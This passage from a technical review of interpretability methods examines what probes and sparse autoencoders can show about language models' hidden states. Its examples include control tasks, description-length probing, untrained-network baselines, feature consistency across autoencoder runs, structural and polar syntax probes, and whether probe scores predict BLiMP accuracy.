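4. Measure how often the probe is right on sentences left out of its training.

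The simplest probe is linear. It gives each label *t* a score, which is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates plus a constant, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(t\mid h)=\frac{e^{\,a_t\cdot h+b_t}}{\sum_u e^{\,a_u\cdot h+b_u}}$$

Language models predict the next word using nearly the same formula as the probe, with words in place of labels. For 45 labels and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, the probe has about 46,000 weights to learn.

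Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its static word vectors. A linear probe on the first of these layers labelled 97.2% of words correctly. The usual argument from such a result has three premises:

- The probe predicts the property on new data.
- It could not do this unless the hidden states carried information about the property.
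- If hidden states carry information in an easily readable form, the model represents the property.

The conclusion would be that ELMo represents parts of speech.

### Memorised words

The new data in this argument are sentences, and most of their words also occur in the training sentences. A probe that can identify the word from its hidden state can learn that word's usual label. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of *walk*, which a probe could learn to label as a verb whatever its role in the sentence. Few words are as ambiguous as *blind*, so learning each word's usual label is enough for high accuracy.

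Hewitt and Liang invented the control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that every *cat* might count as an adverb and every *the* as a plural noun. These labels have nothing to do with grammar or context, so a probe can only learn them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

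| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned almost all the random labels, so its score on the real ones is weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech. The linear probe did equally well on the real labels with much less capacity to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units also limited memorising, with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help.

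Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one ranks higher. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the static word vectors, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small lead in accuracy may come from making each word's identity easier to read rather than from encoding part of speech better.

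Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing the most selective probe favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also object that the random labels remove ambiguity, since *love* is always labelled a noun or always labelled a verb.

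*Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses a prompt to extract labels from the language model. This method scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, called selectivity, would rank it as the worst of the probes compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. A hidden state that identifies its word also determines that word's random label, so success depends on the representation as well as the probe.

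### Other confounds

Word identity and distance are both confounds, properties that tend to accompany the one under study and let a probe succeed without it. Words with a direct grammatical link usually stand close together, so a probe trained to find such links can do well by linking neighbours. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* by inserting adverbs between subject and verb, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*. Separating *mouse* and *moves* by three words lowered the probes' accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. The probes still found grammatical links far more accurately overall than a comparison of the raw hidden states did, so distance explains only part of their success.

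Researchers can use control labels to rule out a confound they have already identified. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will help when copied into a run in which the model answers directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which left position as the only useful clue. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the margin averaged 0.28 for the probes on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for those on Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore doesn't fully explain the probes' scores, but confounds the researchers didn't consider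 could still contribute.

### The sentence already contains the information

The second premise was that a probe could not succeed unless the hidden states carried the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept this but argue that it is trivial. They measure information in bits. Let *H(T)* be our uncertainty about a word's label *T* at the start, and *H(T|R)* the uncertainty that remains once we know its hidden state *R*. The information that the hidden state carries about the label, called mutual information, is the difference:

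$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

A model computes the hidden states of a sentence from that sentence alone, so they cannot contain more information about its grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, whatever the model has learned. An encrypted copy of a sentence also contains all the information in the original, but this does not mean that the cipher represents grammar.

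On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that contains the answer. Researchers should use the most accurate probe available, since a weaker one underestimates the information. Hewitt and Liang had concluded the opposite because their larger probe often labelled *Systems* as a plural proper noun in names such as *Environmental Systems Co.*, an error their linear probe made much less often. They suspected that the larger probe was combining signs of plurality and of proper nouns that ELMo kept separate. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, so it is less misleading.

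They estimated how much information context adds by comparing BERT's hidden states with static word vectors from a program called fastText. These are the figures for English, in bits of uncertainty:

| Property | At the start | Given the static vector | Given BERT's hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| grammatical relation, such as subject or object | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

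Static vectors remove most of the uncertainty. BERT's largest advantage over them in any of the eleven languages studied was 0.55 bits, for English grammatical relations, or about 12% of the starting uncertainty. For part of speech, BERT did better than static vectors in only five languages, so part of speech is a poor test of what a model learns from context.

In Turkish, the static vectors did better than BERT by 0.13 bits, even though BERT's hidden states also identify the word and so contain at least as much information. The probes were trained on a limited number of examples and failed to extract all of it. In practice, probes therefore measure how easy information is to extract as well as how much there is. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

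### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, give a definition. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending one of the 45 possible labels takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. With a probe, it takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gives that label, so a label with a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits.

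Bob needs the same probe to decode the message, so the cost of the probe has to count too. In the simpler of two methods, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at the full price. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels and use them to encode the next block, which brings the total to 0.2%. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger blocks. The total length is

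$$L=n_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=2}^{S}\,\sum_{j\in B_i}\log_2 q_i(y_j\mid h_j)$$

where *K* is the number of possible labels, *n₁* the number of labels in the first block and *S* the number of blocks. For each word *j* in block *Bᵢ*, *qᵢ* is the probability that the probe trained on all earlier blocks gives to the word's label *yⱼ*, given its hidden state *hⱼ*. If a simple rule connects hidden states to labels, the probe learns it from a few examples and the remaining labels are cheap. If the probe has to memorise, the labels stay expensive for longer. The other method counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

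Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo and to the random labels from Hewitt and Liang, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The lengths below are in kilobits and come from the method with blocks.

| Representation | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| static vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| first layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
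| second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the static vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones. This makes sense, since each word always has the same random label, but *blind* has two real labels and only one static vector. However, the random labels took many more bits to send. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings. On the static vectors, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight settings, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

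Measuring description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, answers the objection that hidden states contain only what the sentence contains. If the sentence were well encrypted, the information would still be there, but a probe would find no simple rule for predicting the labels, so sending them would take many bits. Description length still depends on the type of probe and the amount of data. It measures how easily a small network can learn to predict the labels from the hidden states, which may differ from how easily the language model's own later layers can use the same information.

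### Untrained networks

A probe can also easily read out information that the model did not learn to encode. To check for this, researchers probe a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's static vectors through untrained layers, and a linear probe on the output predicted part of speech with 96.3% accuracy, only 0.9 points lower than on the trained first layer. Random layers still mix information from neighbouring words into each hidden state, and a neighbour such as *the* often signals that a noun will follow.

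Voita and Titov made a similar comparison for seven properties, four of which appear here. Each entry gives the accuracy and the description length in kilobits.

| Property | Static vectors | Untrained first layer | Trained first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech | 91.3%, 462 | 95.7%, 294 | 97.8%, 192 |
| type of phrase | 75.9%, 1149 | 77.6%, 1081 | 86.4%, 570 |
| semantic role, such as agent | 81.1%, 381 | 84.4%, 365 | 91.9%, 212 |
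| whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 89.9%, 60 | 90.7%, 65 | 92.9%, 51 |

For part of speech, the trained layer saves 270 kilobits over the static vectors, and the untrained layer saves 168. For phrase type, the trained layer saves 579 kilobits and the untrained layer only 68. Training therefore contributes much more to the encoding of phrase type than to the encoding of part of speech. These proportions are rough, because under the method that counts the probe's weights, the untrained layer provides about half of the saving for phrase type.

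If a property passes all these tests, with a short description, no known confound and a clear advantage over an untrained network, whether the model represents it still depends on what "represents" means. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use the sense common in philosophy, in which a representation is a part of a system whose function is to carry information about something outside it and so to drive behaviour. Testing for such a function requires an intervention, because information can be readable but unused, like some of the "plural" directions that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70M. The third premise, that the model represents easily readable information, is therefore false in this sense.

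### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find properties that someone has thought of and labelled, while sparse autoencoders search hidden states without labels. Sparse autoencoders rely on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a model stores more features than its hidden states have dimensions. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and only a few features are active at a time.

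A two-dimensional example shows how superposition could work. Three features can have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. If only the second feature is active, with a strength of 2, the hidden state is (−1, 1.74). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, and setting the negative values to zero gives the correct strengths of 0, 2 and 0. But if the first two features are both active with a strength of 1, the same calculation gives 0.5 for each instead of 1. If all three are active with a strength of 1, they cancel out and the hidden state is zero. Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active together. It is easier with thousands of dimensions, because a huge number of directions can then be nearly at right angles to each other.

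The autoencoder has to find the directions and the strengths from the hidden states alone. It computes the strengths *z* from a hidden state *x*, then tries to rebuild the hidden state as a sum of directions *dⱼ*:

$$z=\max(0,\,Wx+b),\qquad \hat x=\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features for each hidden state. Another design, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the *k* strongest features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B that has 73,728 features for hidden states of 2,304 numbers and uses between 80 and 320 features at a time.

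Researchers count a feature as interpretable if a short description predicts when it is active. There are too many features to describe by hand, so language models write most of the descriptions. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) explains the procedure, in which one model receives the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". A model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other text, and the accuracy of the predictions is the interpretability score.

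Researchers first used this procedure on single neurons. In GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8 out of 1, partly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which sparse autoencoders are meant to separate. Feldhus and Kopf caution that a high score may reflect the skill of the model making the predictions as well as the quality of the description.

### Different features from the same data

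If a model has a definite set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of one with the features of the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this twice, once using the vectors that detect features and once using the directions that rebuild the hidden state. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

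By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger autoencoders reduced it. Autoencoders with a penalty on activity were more consistent than TopK ones.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable. For example, one autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its closest match in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A single autoencoder therefore misses features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features usefully divide up the hidden states but are not a complete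 list of what the model uses.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders have several replies. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to rebuild the hidden states and preserve the model's predictions, suggesting that the features that vary matter less. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, add that different features can describe the same structure equally well, just as many pairs of directions can describe the same plane. Williams and colleagues question whether a model must have one true set of features. Different sets might suit different purposes, as in biology, where researchers study cells, organs and whole organisms without treating one level as the only real one.

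These replies support using the autoencoder as a tool but leave much of the original hope for it unsupported. If several sets of features are equally good, finding a feature in one run doesn't show that it is a basic unit of the model. Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report consistency between runs as a standard measure, which would at least show readers which features depend on chance.

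### Interpretable features without training

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the untrained baseline to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They trained autoencoders on both the normal and randomised models, had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions.

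The trained and randomised versions of the largest model scored about the same, while in the smallest models the trained version had a clearer lead. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent vector. The scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the scoring procedure does not give high scores regardless of its input.

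In the randomised models, the score seems to measure mostly word identity. Their features tended to respond to one token or a few, whereas features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. Even a random network gives related hidden states to the occurrences of a word. An autoencoder can turn this into a feature for the word *lion*, say, and "the word *lion*" is an easy description to score. The result shows that a high average score is not enough to establish that autoencoders learn more from trained models. Heap and colleagues stress that it does not show that autoencoders learn nothing more from them.

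Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder but not the language model. Working with Gemma 2 2B, they kept either the features' directions or their activation conditions at or near random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used features to edit what the model knew, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. But the loosest restriction still allows some learning, because each direction can move until its cosine with the starting direction falls to 0.8. At that point, its component perpendicular to the starting direction is 0.6 times its length.

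Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial hidden states built from known features. Each hidden state had 100 numbers and combined about 20 features from a set of 3,200, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, found 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. Oddly, TopK was the less consistent design in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Real hidden states may not be sums of independent directions like the artificial ones, so success on this test may not carry over to them.

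### Curved structures

The circle of weekdays and the curve of years are examples of structures that single directions describe badly. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can handle them:

- In capture, a small group of features spans the whole structure, and the same group is active at every point on it.
- In shattering, each feature covers a different part, as if there were a separate feature for each weekday.
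- In dilution, many features overlap, and no small group accounts for the structure.

They trained five types of autoencoder on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B and studied those that accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the hidden states. For each curved structure, they picked the most useful features one by one and measured how well the chosen features rebuilt it. The reconstruction kept improving long after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the structure occupies, which is a sign of dilution.

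Individual features covered small regions or repeating patterns. To represent calendar years, most autoencoders had some features for the last digit, each active on every tenth year, and others for the decade. A researcher who examined these features one at a time would not discover that the years form a curve. Separate features may distort weekdays less, since Gupta and colleagues found that weekdays form separate clusters.

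Bhalla and colleagues blame the habit of interpreting features one by one more than they blame the autoencoders. An autoencoder that rebuilds the hidden states well has to preserve the curve somewhere in its features. To find it, they grouped features that tended to be active together or exclude each other. The grouping, which used no labels, recovered known structures for temperature and colour and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. It is unreliable when a single feature responds to several things, and they describe it as a workaround until better methods exist.

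### What a readout licenses

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about models by the evidence they need. Probes and sparse autoencoders provide evidence of association, and even a strong association cannot support a causal claim. In their example, a probe predicts from a hidden state whether a chatbot will refuse a request. Its success shows that refusal can be decoded at that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the hidden state and the answer. The same reasoning applies to linguistic properties.

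| Result | What it licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts part of speech in new sentences. | Part of speech is decodable from that layer. | The model uses part of speech. |
| The labels take far fewer bits to send than with an untrained network. | Training made the property easier for this kind of probe to learn. | Training encoded it because the model needs it. |
| An autoencoder rebuilds hidden states from a few features each. | Sums of these directions approximate the hidden states. | The directions are the only correct set of features. |
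| A description predicts when a feature is active. | The feature accompanies what the description names in similar text. | The feature makes the model act on it. |

Failure to read out a property is also limited evidence that the property is absent. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A probe that scores pairs of words, the counterpart of a linear probe for this task, was right 89.0% of the time, and a probe with two hidden layers was right 93.9% of the time. Part of that gap may come from memorising, but Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simpler probe cannot extract some information about grammatical structure. Similarly, a feature that is missing from one autoencoder may appear in another. To argue that a property is absent, researchers would have to show that stronger probes also fail, and that the same probes succeed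 on hidden states known to contain it.

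## Syntactic structure in hidden states

Part of speech is a property of single words, but much of syntax concerns relations between words. In *The boys near Anna sleep*, the verb *sleep* agrees with *boys*, even though *Anna* is closer. Dependency grammar represents such relations as a tree, in which every word except the main one depends on another word, its head. Here *boys* depends on *sleep*, *the* and *Anna* depend on *boys*, and *near* depends on *Anna*.

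### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the tree in the distances between hidden states. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path that connects them:

| | the | boys | near | Anna | sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| boys | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
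| near | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Anna | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| sleep | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

These distances determine the whole tree except the direction of the links, because two words at distance 1 must be linked. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) adds that the ranking of the distances from shortest to longest is alone enough to recover the tree.

Hidden states encode much besides syntax, so the probe first multiplies them by a matrix *B*, which can discard what is irrelevant. It then takes the squared distance between the results:

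$$d(i,j)=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

Training adjusts *B* to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances for every pair of words in each training sentence.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones, and the example shows a reason. *The*, *Anna* and *sleep* are each at distance 1 from *boys* and at distance 2 from each other. With ordinary distances, any two of them would have to lie on opposite sides of *boys*, which is impossible for three points. Squared distances can reproduce the table exactly if each link has its own direction:

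- *boys* = (0, 0, 0, 0)
- *the* = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- *sleep* = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- *Anna* = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- *near* = (0, 0, 1, 1)

The difference between *near* and *sleep* is (0, −1, 1, 1), and its squared length is 3, the number of links between them.

A real probe's distances are only approximate. Suppose that it gives 0.8 for *the* and *boys*, 0.9 for *near* and *Anna*, 1.2 for *boys* and *sleep*, 1.4 for *Anna* and *sleep*, and more for all other pairs. To recover a tree, we link the closest pairs first, skip any pair that other links already connect, and stop when all the words are connected. The result, called the minimum spanning tree, here consists of the first four pairs. It wrongly links *Anna* to *sleep*, but its other three links are correct. The usual measure is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of true links that the probe recovers, which here is three out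 of four, or 75%.

Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe in which the squared length of a word's vector represents the word's depth, the number of links between that word and the main word of the sentence. The table gives results on the Penn Treebank.

| Representation | Links recovered (UUAS) | Main word identified |
|---|---|---|
| each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's static vectors | 26.8% | 54.3% |
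| the same vectors after an untrained layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Linking each word to its neighbour gets almost half the links right, so the scores are less impressive than they look. But ELMo's trained layer beats the untrained one by 17 points, which position and word identity can't explain. Recovering the trees also takes few dimensions. The hidden states of ELMo and BERT-large have 1,024, but scores stopped improving when *B* kept more than 64 or 128.

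### The type and direction of links

The structural probe can't distinguish *The cat chases the mouse* from *The mouse chases the cat*, because both have the same undirected tree shape. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) introduced a polar probe, which keeps the distance objective but also uses the direction of the vector between two linked words. The vector from *chases* to its subject *cat*, for example, should be parallel to the vector from *sleep* to its subject *boys*, like the parallel vectors in word analogies. Training pushes the cosine between two such vectors towards 1 if the links are of the same type and towards 0 if they are not.

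Averaging the steps of each type gives a reference direction for that type. The probe labels a new link with the type whose reference direction has the largest absolute cosine with the link's step. The sign of the cosine indicates which of the two words is the head.

The polar probe can't meet both of its objectives exactly. In Noam Chomsky's sentence *Colourless green ideas sleep furiously*, both adjectives modify *ideas*. If the steps from *ideas* to *colourless* and *green* had the same direction and length, the adjectives would be at the same point, even though they are two links apart in the tree. In practice the conflict matters little, since the polar probe recovered undirected trees about as well as the structural probe did.

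Steps in the polar probe's space separated the types of link with a score of 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5. The structural probe scored 0.74, and a polar probe trained on a model with random weights scored 0.50. The raw hidden states scored 0.80 without any probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the raw states scored this high because words of the same part of speech cluster together, and the parts of speech of two linked words partly indicate the type of link.

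A stricter measure requires the link, its direction and its type to all be correct. The polar probe scored 70.2% on BERT-large, 60.6% on Mistral-7B and 62.9% on Llama-2-7B, all at layer 16. BERT may score higher because its hidden states also draw on later words.

### Nonsense words and misleading neighbours

A probe trained on ordinary sentences could learn that *chef* is a more likely subject of *cooked* than *soup* is, and so recover syntactic links from meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this by replacing words in a test set with invented words that had the same part of speech and endings, in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The correct trees stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should have done equally well.

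"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" (Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences and tested them on grammatical nonsense, using representations from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. One was the structural probe, and the other learned distances between words whose minimum spanning tree matches the correct parse tree. On the nonsense sentences, the second probe's UUAS (the percentage of tree edges it recovers) fell by 15.4 points on average, although on BERT it stayed 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that combines static vectors with word positions. The structural probe was scored by the rank correlation between true and predicted distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that uses only the most common tree for each sentence length shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than a baseline that links neighbouring words.

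Hall Maudslay and Cotterell attribute the problem to the probes and draw no conclusion about the models. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they didn't have enough invented words for that. They also warn that undirected trees are easy to predict, because a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees and some are much more common than others. Adding the direction of each link and 36 link types raises the number of possibilities to over a billion, so it is harder to reach the polar probe's scores by exploiting common tree shapes.

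Diego-Simón and colleagues (2025) compared several possible causes of probe errors. Distance between words in the sentence and depth in the syntactic tree mattered most. At a depth of ten links, the probes did no better than raw hidden states. The probability the model assigned to a word made almost no difference. This doesn't contradict the nonsense experiment, because an improbable word, unlike an invented one, still has a meaning that a probe can use.

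The probes also made the mistake in the example above. When a single prepositional phrase separated subject and verb, as in *The mouse by the cat moves*, the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and most of its trees were wrong. It did worse when the nouns were both singular or both plural, presumably because the verb then agreed with both. BERT-large was less prone to the mistake than the next-token models. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes, including training sentences in which most links join neighbouring words, a curved encoding that no linear probe can capture, and errors by the language models. Their experiments don't distinguish between these causes.

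### The evidence as a whole

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, systematically reviewed 3,074 results from 337 papers on syntax in language models, collected up to July 2025. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. In the 56 that compared layers, probes most often did best on the middle layers, though they could usually recover syntax from other layers too.

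This 85% is the share of studies that succeeded (about 125 of 147), not the accuracy of their probes. It may be inflated by publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. A failed probe is especially hard to publish because the fault may lie with the probe rather than the model. Bringing the rate down to 50% would take roughly 100 unpublished failures, which seems unlikely. However, the successes aren't independent. BERT alone accounts for 30% of all the results in the review, and BERT with its variants for 58%. English is the only language in 69% of the papers and one of the languages in 91%. The literature therefore gives much stronger evidence that syntax is decodable from English BERT models than from language models in general.

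The review also covers behaviour, which researchers often test with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 English minimal pairs. One pair is *Many girls insulted themselves* and *Many girls insulted herself*. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Median accuracy was above 85% for every type of agreement, but below 75% for several phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning, such as quantifiers, which noun a pronoun can refer to, and words like *ever* that normally need a negative. The best model still matched or beat people in 7 of 11 categories. These medians are weak evidence about current models, since most of the review's data come from BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT.

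Probing studies, by contrast, recovered syntactic information about equally often for phenomena that models handle well and for those they handle badly. Graichen and colleagues take this to suggest that a successful probe is not, by itself, a reliable measure of how good a model's syntactic representations are.

### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested the connection directly by asking whether models with better probe scores also do better on BLiMP. They studied 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, RoBERTa and T5, and trained three probes on each:

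- the structural probe
- an orthogonal version, which rotates the hidden states and then stretches or shrinks each coordinate
- a head-word probe, which picks out the head of each word and so recovers direction as well

Models with better hidden states in general might do well on both probes and BLiMP, even if syntax had nothing to do with it. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe to predict the distance between two words' static GloVe vectors, using only pairs with the same part of speech. This task depends on the quality of the hidden states but not on sentence structure.

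They then fitted a straight line predicting each model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score on the same sentences. R² is adjusted for the number of predictors, so it can be slightly negative. The *p*-value is the probability of getting a slope at least as far from zero as the fitted one if probe score and accuracy were unrelated.

| Probe | Slope | Adjusted R² | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| structural | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.117 |
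| orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| head-word | 0.000 | −0.033 | 0.998 |
| control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.032 | 0.165 |

None of the syntactic probes significantly predicted overall accuracy on BLiMP, and the structural probe did barely better than the control probe. When Agarwal and colleagues split BLiMP into 13 phenomena, the only syntactic probes with significant results were the structural and orthogonal probes, both on anaphor agreement (*themselves* against *herself*). They are cautious about this result because the control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which have no obvious connection with its task.

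A score for a whole tree includes many links that don't affect the choice between two sentences. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at the one link that should matter, which they call the critical edge. In *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*, it joins *prints* and *aggravate*. They examined two difficult sets of agreement pairs and two sets where the critical edge joins a question word to the verb it is the object of. For most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time in three of the four sets. Unrelated outcomes could match this often. For example, a probe that is right on 70% of sentences and a model that is right on 60% would match 54% of the time by chance.

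Whole-tree scores were also poor predictors of which pairs a model would get right. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models whose average UUAS was significantly higher on the pairs they passed than on those they failed.

These results are strong evidence against using probe scores to rank models by their command of grammar, but much weaker evidence that the probes detect nothing real. All 32 models might encode syntax well enough for most of BLiMP but differ in how easily a linear probe can extract it. Their BLiMP scores might then differ for other reasons, such as how well they have learned the words. With only 32 models, a modest relationship could also go undetected. The figures for the structural probe imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.30 for the slope.

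The mismatch on critical edges is harder to dismiss, but some of it may come from the probes. Both agreement sets have a distracting noun between subject and verb, and Diego-Simón and colleagues found that such nouns cause probe errors. The two tests also use different information. The probe uses the hidden state of *aggravate* itself, whereas a next-token model has to assign a probability to *aggravate* before processing it. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, so their study doesn't show whether the models use the links that the probes recover.

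### Grammaticality and probability

BLiMP treats the more probable sentence as the one the model prefers, but probability and grammaticality are different. *The key to the cabinets are on the table* is ungrammatical, but people make this mistake, and the sentence is probably more likely to occur than a long, correct sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole. Minimal pairs avoid this problem by keeping the rest of the sentence the same. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, asked whether hidden states distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences even when the sentences are not matched in this way.

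Researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made a damaged copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the copies using the hidden state of the last token, and tested it on sentences with human judgements. They used six versions of Llama, Gemma and OLMo with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

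These results are for Gemma-2-9B. For single sentences, the score is the chance that a random acceptable sentence ranks above a random unacceptable one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Test | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| English minimal pairs (BLiMP) | 75% | 88% |
| English single sentences (CoLA) | 64% | 80% |
| Swedish single sentences | 66% | 83% |
| Dutch minimal pairs | 86% | 84% |

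Wang and colleagues divided the log-probability of each sentence by its length, which worked better than using the total. The probe beat this measure on all three English benchmarks in all six models. Although it was trained only on English, the probe usually did better on other languages too, except on the Dutch pairs. It also did worse on English pairs with ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words the reader can fill in.

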